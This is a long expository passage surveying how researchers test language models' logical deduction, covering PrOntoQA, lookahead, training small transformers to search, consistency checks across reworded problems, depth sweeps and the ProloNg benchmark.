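At line 11, the model could still have returned to "dumpus" and used the right rule, as InstructGPT sometimes did in other problems. Saparov and He counted the lines between each misleading step and the next line that belonged to the gold proof, and found that the longer the model had been away from that proof, the less likely it was to return.

One possible reason is that the eight solved examples in the prompt never showed a wrong turn, so the model had no example of turning back to follow. Saparov and He tried to fix this with examples that included wrong turns and used depth-first search, which explores one branch to its end and then goes back to try another. On 100 problems in the hardest setting (five hops, invented categories, reverse order), valid proof accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.545 for the ordinary prompt.

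They also tried self-consistency, which means sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. The model wrote 40 attempts at each problem. A program grouped the attempts that translated into the same formulas, added up the probability scores in each group, and kept the group with the highest total. Accuracy was 0.56.

Individual cases suggest why voting didn't help. In the problem about whether Polly is angry, the model gave the words of the correct proof an average probability of about 95%, but it gave those of one wrong proof, which ends with the made-up rule about rompuses, about 98%. If the model gives a wrong proof a higher probability than the correct one, taking more samples doesn't help, and neither would a decoding method that looks for the most probable proof overall. With 100 problems, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the two experiments rule out a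 large improvement but could easily have missed one of five points.

### Lookahead

The number of hops is a poor measure of how hard it is to choose the next step. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, use a different measure, lookahead, which is how many steps ahead one must search to know which next step is right. In one of their examples, Alice is a mammal and the task is to prove that Alice can shiver. Two of the rules apply to mammals, and each leads on to another:

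```
mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
mammal → has fur → sheds
```

One step ahead, neither branch has reached the goal, so there is no way to choose between them. Two steps ahead, the upper branch has reached it, so the lookahead is 2.

Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let the side branches be the other paths from the start that share only the start with P. The lookahead is the length of P or of the longest side branch, whichever is shorter, because a solver can stop searching once it finds the goal or has followed every side branch to its end.

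A very long proof can therefore have a small lookahead. If no branch leaves the path, the lookahead is 1 even when the goal is a thousand steps away, because each point allows only one next step. If the path forks once at the start and the side branch ends after two steps, the lookahead is at most 2. Unlike proof length, lookahead measures how much a solver has to search before writing the next line.

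By this measure, every choice in Alex's problem has a lookahead of 1. At zumpus, the side branch is "feisty", which leads nowhere, like the properties of tumpuses, wumpuses and impuses. At dumpus, the goal is one step away. All PrOntoQA chains work like this, since each category has at most one link upwards and one property. So InstructGPT's planning failures happened where it needed to look only one step ahead and the question had already named the property to look for. PrOntoQA can show that a model ignores the goal when it chooses a rule, but not how far the model can search.

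### Teaching small models to search

Saparov and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to search. They trained very small transformers from scratch on graphs, which are sets of points connected by arrows, to predict the next point on the way from a start to a goal. This is the same task as choosing the next step of a proof. When they replaced the arrows with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training went much the same way.

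The models' accuracy depended mostly on the problems they were trained on. In randomly drawn graphs the lookahead is nearly always 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A generator that draws its problems at random will therefore produce hardly any that require search, whether for training or testing. A model trained on 883 million randomly drawn problems was inaccurate even at a lookahead of 5, which occasionally appeared in its training data. Another model was almost perfect on all the test sets after training on problems that were spread equally across every lookahead and built so that simple heuristics didn't help.

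Saparov and colleagues changed the connections inside the successful models one at a time and watched how the answers changed, which revealed the method the models had learned. For each point, the model stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer has recorded that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The sets can double in size with every layer, so a few layers could in principle search a long way. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a related result for models that write out a depth-first search. Two layers are enough to search efficiently, and each further layer doubles the distance the model can check before each move.

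The models merged smaller sets than they could have. One model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also worked on lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not on larger ones.

The chance of successfully training an eight-layer model also became vanishingly small as the graphs grew. Making the models bigger didn't help on graphs of 31 points. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier, since three or four layers were then enough, but these models also struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger models, or training that starts with easy problems, might do better.

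### What reasoning models overlook

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, applied the same measure to full-sized models. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, had looked nearly perfect on NLGraph, an older set of graph problems, but even its hard problems have an average lookahead below 2. On those hard problems, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o.

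Their own set, DeepRD, has lookaheads from 2 to 800, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. Each problem comes in two versions. One lists the arrows of a graph and asks for the whole path to the goal. The other turns the arrows into sentences with invented words ("If someone is cetgu, they are imuack") and asks only for the next step of the proof.

On the graphs, accuracy dropped abruptly to zero as the lookahead rose. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others. Each combination of lookahead and branches has only ten problems, so 10% may be a single problem.

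On the proofs, accuracy dropped much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It then levelled off at about one half with two branches and one quarter with four, which is what choosing a branch at random would give. The answer is a single step, so the task has the same weakness as a true-or-false label.

Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each answer had ended, to see whether the models had run out of room to write, an objection that critics had raised against an earlier study of reasoning models on puzzles. R1 and o3-mini rarely hit the length limit, and they tended to write less as the lookahead grew.

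They also tested chains with no branches, up to 1,536 steps long. The models stayed accurate to greater depths on these but eventually failed, even though the lookahead is only 1. When the arrows were listed in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. So lookahead isn't the only source of difficulty. Finding the one arrow that continues the path in a long shuffled list is also hard enough to cause errors.

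The failures in R1's chains of thought are mostly of this kind. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 failed chains of thought for graphs with three branches and a lookahead of at least 300. In 20 of them, R1 had answered that there was no path, although every problem has one, and in the other 20 it had given a wrong path. A chain of thought can contain more than one type of mistake.

| Kind of mistake in R1's search | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
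|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a needed arrow partway along | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overlooked an arrow leaving the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Made up an arrow | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In a typical "no path" answer, R1 looked for the arrows leaving some point, missed one that was in the list, and so dropped the correct branch. It then searched the remaining branches correctly, found no path, and concluded that none existed. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, R1 both overlooked an arrow and made one up, much as InstructGPT invented a rule when it ran out of real ones.

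In both models, a single early mistake made the proof fail, and most of the lines after it were individually correct. InstructGPT picked the wrong one of two rules and rarely went back, while R1 searched the alternatives but overlooked a premise. The comparison is rough, since R1 was working on enormous graphs and InstructGPT on 18 short sentences. It still suggests that a failed proof from a reasoning model needs a different check, in which a program looks for premises the model never considered, because each line it wrote may be valid.

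### Deduction without written steps

Before writing each line, a model has to choose its next step using only the computation inside the network. How many steps ahead it can work out this way affects how often it chooses the wrong one. Researchers measure this by asking for the answer, or for the next step, with no written reasoning first.

Vompa and Tammet (May 2026) tried this on open models with about 30 billion parameters, using one solved example and proofs of up to six steps. On problems from the labels-first generator, the models were at chance from depth 2 onwards. On rules-first problems, they fell below 70% beyond depth 2. When Qwen 3 could write out its steps, it scored above 90% on both kinds of problem. This suggests that it could follow the rules but couldn't do more than about one round of deduction without writing it down. The higher scores on rules-first problems may be partly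 due to cues in that generator, such as the number of rules.

This limit depends partly on the number of layers. Vompa and Tammet also trained their own small models to answer directly, and found that adding layers, from 8 to 128, closed the gap with written reasoning on proofs as deep as those in training. On deeper proofs, the models still needed to write out the steps.

Huang and colleagues tested how far training can push an existing language model. They fine-tuned models to give the next step of a proof immediately, on problems from a modified version of DeepRD. One of their illustrations uses a family:

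```
Bob → Carol → David → Eve
Bob → George → Helen
```

The arrows lead from child to parent. Bob is Alice's father, and the task is to prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother. The model has to choose Carol over George, Bob's other parent. Huang and colleagues count the lookahead as 3, because Eve is three steps from Bob. The formula above gives 2, because George's side of the family ends with Helen. The two counts differ in whether they include noticing that a branch has ended as a step, which matters little for large lookaheads.

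Their method was a curriculum, in which training began with easy problems and moved to harder ones in stages. In the main comparison, the largest lookahead rose by 8 at each stage, and the model moved on when it got 98% of recent problems right. The number of invented words in use grew with the lookahead. The comparison model trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, with the same amount of computation.

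For lookaheads up to 128, both methods reached 98%, but the curriculum needed 1.25 to 2.27 times less computation. At 256, the small model Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) reached 98% with the curriculum and got stuck at about 45% without it. Picking at random between the two branches in the deepest problems would get half of them right, so the model without the curriculum had probably learned little about searching. Training also stalled when difficulty rose in large jumps, as it did at a lookahead of 128 with stages of 64.

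Progress slowed as the lookahead grew, even with small stages. Huang and colleagues fitted the curve L = L_max × (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ)), where L is the lookahead reached, C is the computation used, and L_max, C₀ and k are fitted values. L_max is the limit the curve approaches as training continues.

| Model | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 51 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 82 |
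| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 235 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 324 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, without its earlier language training | 120 |

The Pythia models differ mainly in size, so the first three rows suggest that larger models can look further ahead. This goes against the earlier finding that size doesn't help, and the curriculum and earlier language training may both be partly why. Qwen3 has a higher ceiling than Pythia models several times its size, so something besides size matters too. The number of layers probably doesn't set these ceilings, because if each layer can double the search distance, eight layers are enough for a distance of 256, and all of these models have more than eight.

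The evidence for a ceiling is stronger for some models than for others. Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 75, close to its fitted ceiling of 82, and used about 42% of its computation on the last five steps. When fitted to the first 70% of its training, a curve with a ceiling predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one step, compared with 16 steps for a curve without one. For Qwen3-0.6B the typical errors were 17 steps with a ceiling and 24 without, so its fitted ceiling of 324 is more of a guess. The ceilings are also specific to this training method, and a different one might raise them.

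The trained models also did better on several tests in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured whether longer lookahead leads a model to take fewer wrong turns when it does write out its reasoning.

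## Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other

A model that answers True to the problem about Fae may have applied the rule about carnivores, may have guessed, or may answer True to most questions. One way to find out is to read its reasoning. Another is to ask more questions that can be answered with the same reasoning, because a model that follows the rule should get all of them right. The second method needs only the answers, so it also works on models whose makers hide the reasoning.

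A generator can write the extra questions easily because it stores each problem as formulas and can work out how a change affects the answer. The Fae problem gives a family like this:

| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is it true that Fae is not herbivorous? | True |
| Reorder the premises | "Fae is a cat" comes last | True |
| Rename the categories | Cats become wumpuses, carnivores become tumpuses | True |
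| Restate a rule in an equivalent form | "No carnivore is herbivorous" becomes "Nothing herbivorous is a carnivore" | True |
| Negate the question | Is it true that Fae is herbivorous? | False |
| Remove a premise the proof needs | "All cats are carnivores" disappears | Unknown |

Changes that alter the correct answer are best for catching a bias. A model that always answers True gets the first four rows right and the last two wrong. Removing a premise changes the answer here only in an open world. In a closed world, "Fae is not herbivorous" stays True without the premise, because nothing proves that Fae is herbivorous.

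### Scoring a whole family at once

Suppose a model gets 95% of single questions right, and a test counts a family of four questions as right only if all four answers are right. If the errors are independent, the model gets 0.95⁴ of the families right, or about 81%. If the model always misses either all four questions in a family or none, it gets 95% of the families right. The gap is wider at 70% accuracy per question, where the two figures are 24% and 70%.

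The family score therefore gives information that the average doesn't. A model near the upper figure fails certain problems however the test words them. A model near the lower figure can fail any problem, so a right answer to one version is weak evidence that it will get the next one right.

ProloNg's matched pairs of provable and unprovable statements are already small families of related questions. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "not provable" almost every time. It got 47% of single questions right, which looks like guessing, but it got both questions right in at most 3% of pairs.

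Agreement between answers is a weaker requirement than correctness. A model that answers Unknown to everything always gives matching answers to equivalent questions, even when those answers are wrong. A test-maker therefore needs to report how often both answers in a pair are right, how often both are wrong, and how often only one is right.

### One line of people, described twice

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report all three shares. They count a model as competent at a rule only if it answers every size and every equivalent version of a problem correctly. A finite test can show that a model fails this condition, but can't show that the model meets it.

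Each problem puts people in a line and describes each pair of neighbours, in random order, with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem has a second version that turns some premises around ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles them all. The lines doubled in length from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each of the nine lengths. Six models answered yes or no with little or no reasoning beforehand.

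The table gives percentages over all lengths. The last column is the product of the two accuracies, which is how often the model would answer both versions correctly if its errors on them were independent.

| Model | First version right | Rewritten version right | Both right | Both right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
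| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 29.6 |

Every model's "both right" figure is closer to the one expected if its errors on the two versions were independent than to the highest possible one, which is the lower of its two accuracies. The comparison is rough because the "both right" column leaves out pairs with an unreadable answer. Mixing short and long lines also makes errors look more clustered than they are, since long lines are harder in both versions, so the real figures are probably even closer to independence.

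Similar average accuracy can hide inconsistent answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the two versions differs by only two points, but it got exactly one version right in a third of the pairs. It got only one version right in 278 pairs and only the other in 314, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the averages. GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the first version of the longest lines, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs.

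Jiang and Zhai separate real agreement from a habit of answering yes with the measure κ = (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the observed agreement, e = q² + (1 − q)² is the agreement expected by chance, and q is the share of yes answers. A model that answers yes 80% of the time, whatever the question, agrees with itself 68% of the time, and its κ is zero. Qwen3.5-9B reached 75.3% agreement on lines of eight people, but its κ averaged 0.00 over all lengths. In another experiment, switching off selected parts of the smaller Qwen3-8B raised its agreement from 81% to 93%, but lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points on one version and 7.5 on the other.

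Reshuffling the premises alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Turning every premise around lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. InstructGPT had trouble with premises in reverse order on PrOntoQA, but the small effect of reshuffling here doesn't contradict that, because both versions were already in random order.

Wording also affected the results. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 fell from 93.1% to 70.9% on the first version and answered yes to 78% of the questions, although yes was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4% to 86.2%. It scored 87.1% with invented words for comparisons, but only 54.6% on the rewritten version with invented words for directions, even though the problem stated which words were opposites.

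These failures are weak evidence about how well models handle long deductions. The person at either end of the line appears in only one premise, and that premise is enough to answer the question. If the only premise about Amy is that she is in front of Bob, then she is at the front. A longer line therefore adds text to search but doesn't necessarily add hops.

Written reasoning made GPT-5.4's answers much more consistent. With reasoning switched off, it gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs, compared with 96.0% at low reasoning effort and 99.4% at high effort. On a separate set with lines of 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94% on the first version and 65% on the rewritten one. Length may not be the only cause of the weaker results, because Jiang and Zhai also changed the wording of this set. At low effort, the answers agreed in 82.5% of pairs on the same set,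 but accuracy was only 64.5% on the first version and 53.0% on the rewritten one, so in many of the matching pairs both answers were wrong.

A limit on output length can also make a model look inconsistent. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer in 99.9% of the pairs it finished within its limit of 24,000 tokens. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowers this to 75.4%.

### Asking for evidence along with the answer

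A model's yes-or-no answer should also agree with the evidence the model gives for it. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with lists of conditions such as "Either Ann is on the Red team or Bob is on the Blue team". The model decides whether all the conditions can hold together. If it answers yes, it must give an arrangement that satisfies them, which a program then checks.

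The simplest impossible lists form a loop. Written as if-then statements, one such loop is:

- If Ann is on Red, Bob is on Red.
- If Bob is on Red, Ann is on Blue.
- If Ann is on Blue, Cy is on Red.
- If Cy is on Red, Ann is on Red.

Ann can't be on either team. Researchers can make the loop as long as they want and control how many arrangements satisfy the solvable lists. The table gives results, in percent, for lists of about 100 conditions. The solvable lists are of the kind Es-sebbani and colleagues call MonoBridge, in which a single condition links two otherwise separate groups. Each figure covers ten lists in six wordings.

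| Model | Impossible lists: answered no | Possible lists: answered yes | Possible lists: gave a valid arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 76.7 | 91.7 | 23.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 51.7 | 88.3 | 1.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 45.0 | 83.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0 | 100.0 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |

Llama got a perfect score on the possible lists mostly because it tended to answer yes, as it also did on 88.3% of the impossible ones. GPT-OSS-120B had a weaker bias toward yes, at 26.4% over all lengths, and gave a correct arrangement for about half of its yes answers. Finding an arrangement is harder than deciding whether one exists, so a wrong arrangement doesn't prove that the model guessed yes. Wrong arrangements together with yes answers to impossible lists are much stronger evidence of guessing.

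The models' scores changed even when the problem stayed logically the same. Shuffling the conditions affected scores on every kind of list and improved them on one. When Es-sebbani and colleagues doubled a list of 50 conditions by adding a copy with new names, it was about as hard for the models as a list of 100 different conditions. Solving one half gives the solution to the other, but the models rarely used this shortcut.

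Two other models, both versions of Phi-4, got none of the impossible lists of this length right. This may be partly because they had a lower limit on output length, which cut off 14.9% of one model's answers and 30.5% of the other's. Cut-off answers counted as wrong.

### Rewriting problems that already exist

A consistency test doesn't need a generator if someone has already translated the problems into logic. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks whether related inputs give properly related outputs, even when the correct output is unknown. The problems come from three existing sets, mostly FOLIO, a human-curated collection of English problems with matching formulas. The paper applies 20 kinds of meaning-preserving rewrites to the formulas, and a language model turns the results back into English.

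Six models were tested on 3,091 pairs and asked for written reasoning. The table shows how often the answers to a pair differed, averaged over the models.

| What changes | Example | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| The set of premises | Reorder them, or state one twice | 16.3% |
| The form of a statement | "If a then b" becomes "not a, or b" | 24.8% |
| The names | "Has chat features" becomes "has property Q" | 33.1% |
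| The conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

Single-model rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original problems right, but only 56.8% of the pairs. In another 16.4% of pairs, it gave the same wrong answer twice, an error that comparing the two answers can't detect.

Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When DeepSeek Reasoner was prompted to write out its reasoning, its accuracy on the original problems rose from 61.8% to 72.4%, but the share of pairs with different answers also rose, from 20.7% to 29.4%. Without that instruction, many of its answers had been consistently wrong. Adding solved examples brought the share back down to 20.5% and raised accuracy to 81.8%.

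### Steps a model writes and then rejects

Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare a model's answers on two different tasks, writing a proof step and judging whether that step is valid. In one ProofGrid proof, GPT-5.2 wrote that A15 follows from "A16 or A15". It doesn't, because A16 could be true and A15 false. When they repeatedly showed GPT-5.2 this step alone, it reliably rejected the step and gave that counterexample.

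They repeated the comparison with nine leading models. From each proof with a logical error, they took one faulty step and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. This gave 928 steps, ranging from 58 for GPT-5.2 to 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models rejected every one. The models also rated the difficulty of these questions on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5, and no model's average reached 2.

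This experiment has no matching set of valid steps, so a model inclined to reject everything would also have scored 100%. However, the models gave appropriate counterexamples, which a habit of rejecting wouldn't produce. This is good evidence that these models knew the rules they broke, and that their errors came from applying them in the middle of a long proof.

The Epistemic Stability Index turns such contradictions into a number between 0 and 1. It takes two sets of a model's judgements, such as verdicts on single steps and the steps in its proofs. Let f be the share of judgements in the second set that conflict with at least one in the first. The simple version of the index is 1 − f. The version that Arkoudas and Batzoglou prefer penalises small amounts of contradiction more:

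ESI = 1 − log(1 + γf) / log(1 + γ)

The parameter γ, set to 5, controls how severe the penalty is. A model that contradicts itself on 4% of its steps scores 0.90 instead of 0.96, and one that does so on 10% scores 0.77 instead of 0.90.

The index depends heavily on which judgements go into the second set. Using only the 928 faulty steps would give every model a score of 0, because each faulty step counts as a contradiction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore require testers to choose the second set without looking at the first. They estimate that logical errors made up between 0.9% of proof lines for GPT-5.2 and 4.0% for GPT-5, so a random sample of proof steps would contain far fewer contradictions.

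### When the two versions mean different things

A model may give different answers because the rewritten problem no longer means the same as the original. One of LGMT's own examples of a failure has this defect. The question is whether a certain text summarisation model was trained with supervised learning, and one premise is that the model "is trained with machine learning algorithms". The formula for this premise means only that any algorithm used to train the model is a machine learning algorithm, which would be true even if no algorithm had been used to train it.

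After renaming, the premises follow the formulas, and the conclusion starts with "There exists at least one x". The tested model answered True to the English version and Unknown to the renamed one. Both answers are right, because the English version implies that some algorithm trained the model and the formulas don't.

To check for changes of meaning, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 reported contradictions, had GPT-5.4 flag doubtful ones, and examined the 54 flagged cases by hand. They found five false alarms, or 1.4% of the sample. But the check compared the rewritten sentences with the rewritten formulas, so it would miss a mismatch between the original English and its formula. Renaming exposes such mismatches because it rewrites many sentences from their formulas, while reordering doesn't change the wording. This may partly explain why renaming produced twice as many contradictions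 as changing the set of premises did.

A solver can confirm that two sets of formulas are equivalent. The software tool that Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) describe, also called *LGMT*, does this when a user adds a new kind of rewrite. It applies the rewrite to five sample problems, uses Z3 to check whether each result is equivalent to the original, and rejects the rewrite if any is not. Checking every pair would be better, since five samples can't prove that a rewrite is always safe, but either check would cover only the formulas and not the English text.

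The safest way to keep the meaning the same is to write both versions from formulas with the same templates, as a PrOntoQA-style generator can. Templates can still be ambiguous. Five of the six wordings that Es-sebbani and colleagues used include "or both", while the one about teams doesn't, so a reader could take its "or" to mean exactly one of the two. Scores were similar across the six, which suggests that the models interpreted that wording as intended. When a language model instead rewrote the conditions as detective, spy or heist stories, accuracy fell by about 25 points. A validator had confirmed most of the stories' clauses, but the drop still combines difficulty in reading with difficulty in reasoning.

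Another control is to replace English with symbols. GPT-5.2's mistake about A15 can't come from ambiguous wording, since the step has only one reading. But switching to symbols can also change a model's score, because models handle some notations better than others. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, trained two small models on the same problems in several notations. On one set, the larger model scored 0.69 out of 1 in English and 0.28 in standard logical notation, while the smaller one scored 0.13 and 0.29. A fair symbolic control therefore compares equivalent versions within one notation.

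### When the model answers by chance

Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model is right with probability p on every attempt, exactly one of two attempts will be right 2p(1 − p) of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy across the two versions on lines of 1,024 people, which would give 39%. It got exactly one version right in 32.7% of pairs, so chance alone could produce that much disagreement even if the rewriting had no effect.

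Random changes in a model's answers don't favour either version. GPT-5-mini's 278 changes one way and 314 the other fit that pattern. But the losses of 9.1 and 11.2 points when Jiang and Zhai turned every premise around are far too large to be chance, and show that the wording has a real effect.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the randomness by making the models always choose the most likely word, except for the reasoning models, which don't allow this setting. This makes answers to the same prompt more repeatable, but not necessarily more stable when the wording changes. If a model is almost undecided between True and Unknown, a slight rewording can change its answer, and the test then counts this as a contradiction even though the model had no firm answer.

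Repeated runs separate disagreement caused by rewriting a problem from disagreement that occurs even when the wording stays the same. The tester gives the model each version several times and compares how often answers differ within a version with how often they differ between versions. Only the extra disagreement between versions comes from the rewriting. Disagreement within a version still counts against the model, because a model that reliably applied the rule would give the same answer each time.

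## Adding steps until models fail

A depth sweep adds steps to a problem while keeping its wording the same, unlike a consistency test, which changes the wording and keeps the difficulty fixed. The tester generates the same number of problems at each of several depths, gives them all to one model, and plots accuracy against depth. A model that applied rules the way an interpreter does would be equally accurate at every depth. Real models tend to stay near 100% at first and then fall, and people usually quote the depth where the fall begins. That depth depends a good deal on how the tester set up the sweep.

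### Setting up the sweep

The right answers need to be balanced between True and False at every depth. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of up to 128 uses of modus ponens, and most stayed at or near 100% accuracy. But the right answer to every question was True, so a model that always wrote "True" would also have scored 100%.

Some of the models probably did something close to that. Seven of the sixteen were ordinary chat models limited to 128 output tokens, and all seven got every 128-step chain right, including models with seven or eight billion parameters. On another set, where the right answer was always "Indeterminate", six of the seven scored zero and the other got one of 320 questions right. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found in *ImplicitHop* that the accuracy of open models without a chain of thought falls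 sharply as steps are added, so flawless deduction over 128 steps is an unlikely explanation.

The chance line shows the score expected from guessing, which is one half with two possible answers and one third with three. A model that scores near the line may not have guessed, but given the same answer every time or refused to answer. Refusals look like guesses in the score if the tester counts them as "False", as McGinness and Baumgartner did.

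A confidence interval shows how far a score could be from the line by luck. McGinness and Baumgartner used the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%:

p± = (np + z²/2 ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

Here n is the number of problems, p is the share the model got right, and z sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 3 for 99.7%). With 300 problems and z = 3, a score between about 41% and 59% is consistent with guessing. With 20 problems, the range is 30% to 70% even at z = 1.96, and a perfect score is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

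Small samples cause more trouble when the tester looks for a breaking point. Islam and colleagues used 20 problems per chain length and defined the breaking point as the first length where accuracy fell below 95%, so two mistakes at any length were enough to count as breaking. A model that was right 98% of the time at every length would still have about a 39% chance of appearing to break at one or more of their eight lengths.

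Reasoning models also need a high enough output limit. An answer cut off by the limit is weak evidence about the model's logic, so Islam and colleagues excluded such answers from accuracy and reported them separately. This is fairer than counting them as wrong, but it can inflate a model's score. At 128 steps, only 3 of 20 answers from one version of Phi-4 counted, and all three were right, so it scored 100%, with a Wilson interval from 44% to 100%. It is safer to report the shares of answers that were right, wrong, refused and cut off at each depth.

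Finally, testers should check what else changes with depth. Juran and colleagues found that longer proofs in FLD×2 use more general statements, and that at a given proof length, including one lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 20 to 40 points. Many of these statements begin with "something", which the models often took to mean one particular thing. Changing only such words, for example "something that" to "everything that", raised accuracy from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are borderline given the sample size. If they are real, the English wording of FLD×2 accounts for some of the apparent difficulty with depth.

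### How models exhausted PrOntoQA

McGinness and Baumgartner tested models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on the same 300 PrOntoQA problems, 100 each with one, two and three steps. The problems had scrambled real categories and distractors, which they considered the hardest conditions. They used up to six prompts per model. One gave only the problem, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one added a solved example, and three explained a search strategy, such as working backwards from the question.

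| Model | Year | Plain prompt | Best prompt | Tokens written with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2023 | 47% | 69% | 20 |
| Gemini (first release) | 2023 | 48% | 77% | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83% | 98.7% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73.3% | 98.3% | 88 |
| Claude Opus | 2024 | 83% | 97.3% | 316 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3% | 95.3% | 300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 94.3% | 97% | 1,812 |
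| o3 | 2025 | 96.7% | 100% | 891 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.7% | 100% | 214 |

GPT-3 and the first Gemini were at chance with the plain prompt. GPT-4 got 83% while writing little more than "True" or "False", and asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 75%. It reached 98.7% with instructions for working backwards, which no 2024 model beat. The 2024 models improved mainly with the plain prompt, where GPT-4o and Claude wrote out their reasoning without being asked. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute this to training or hidden prompts. The reasoning models of 2025 closed most of the remaining gap.

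Differences of a few points in the table mean little. The best-prompt score is the highest of up to six, which favours lucky results, and some scores are based on fewer than 300 problems because of API errors and budget limits. One of o3's two perfect scores comes from only 123 problems. Elsewhere, the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's plain-prompt score as 89.7%, probably because someone swapped two digits.

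By late 2026, the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) ran five recent models on 200 PrOntoQA problems. Asked for only the label, four of the five got every problem right, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 76%. With a short chain of thought, the average was 99.5%. Canoğlu and Qara call the test saturated and keep it as a sanity check.

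Weaker models still do poorly on the five-hop problems. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the older Qwen2.5-7B, which got 55.2% with a plain prompt and 67.6% with a chain of thought.

### ProloNg

Al-Negheimish and colleagues built ProloNg to test reasoning well beyond five hops. It has 2,400 questions, 200 at each even depth from 0 to 22. They ran it on eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They set the reasoning effort to high where a model had that setting, and allowed 64,000 output tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models.

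All eight models were nearly perfect at shallow depths, so they could parse Prolog's notation. Most were near chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to chance at 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for that score is 60% to 73%, so GPT-5.5 was still above chance.

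The same three researchers, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, had stated the result more strongly in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference. They wrote that all the models fail to beat chance as the depth grows. The October 2026 paper supports this for most of the models but not for GPT-5.5 at depth 20.

The models failed mostly by answering "unprovable" too often, not by guessing. As the programs grew, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave that answer more and more often, and by depths 16 to 18 they rarely gave any other, which kept their scores near 50%. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this a conservative bias, and GPT-5.5 had a milder form of it. To show that a statement is unprovable, a model only has to find one missing fact, but to show that it is provable, it has to confirm every branch of the proof.

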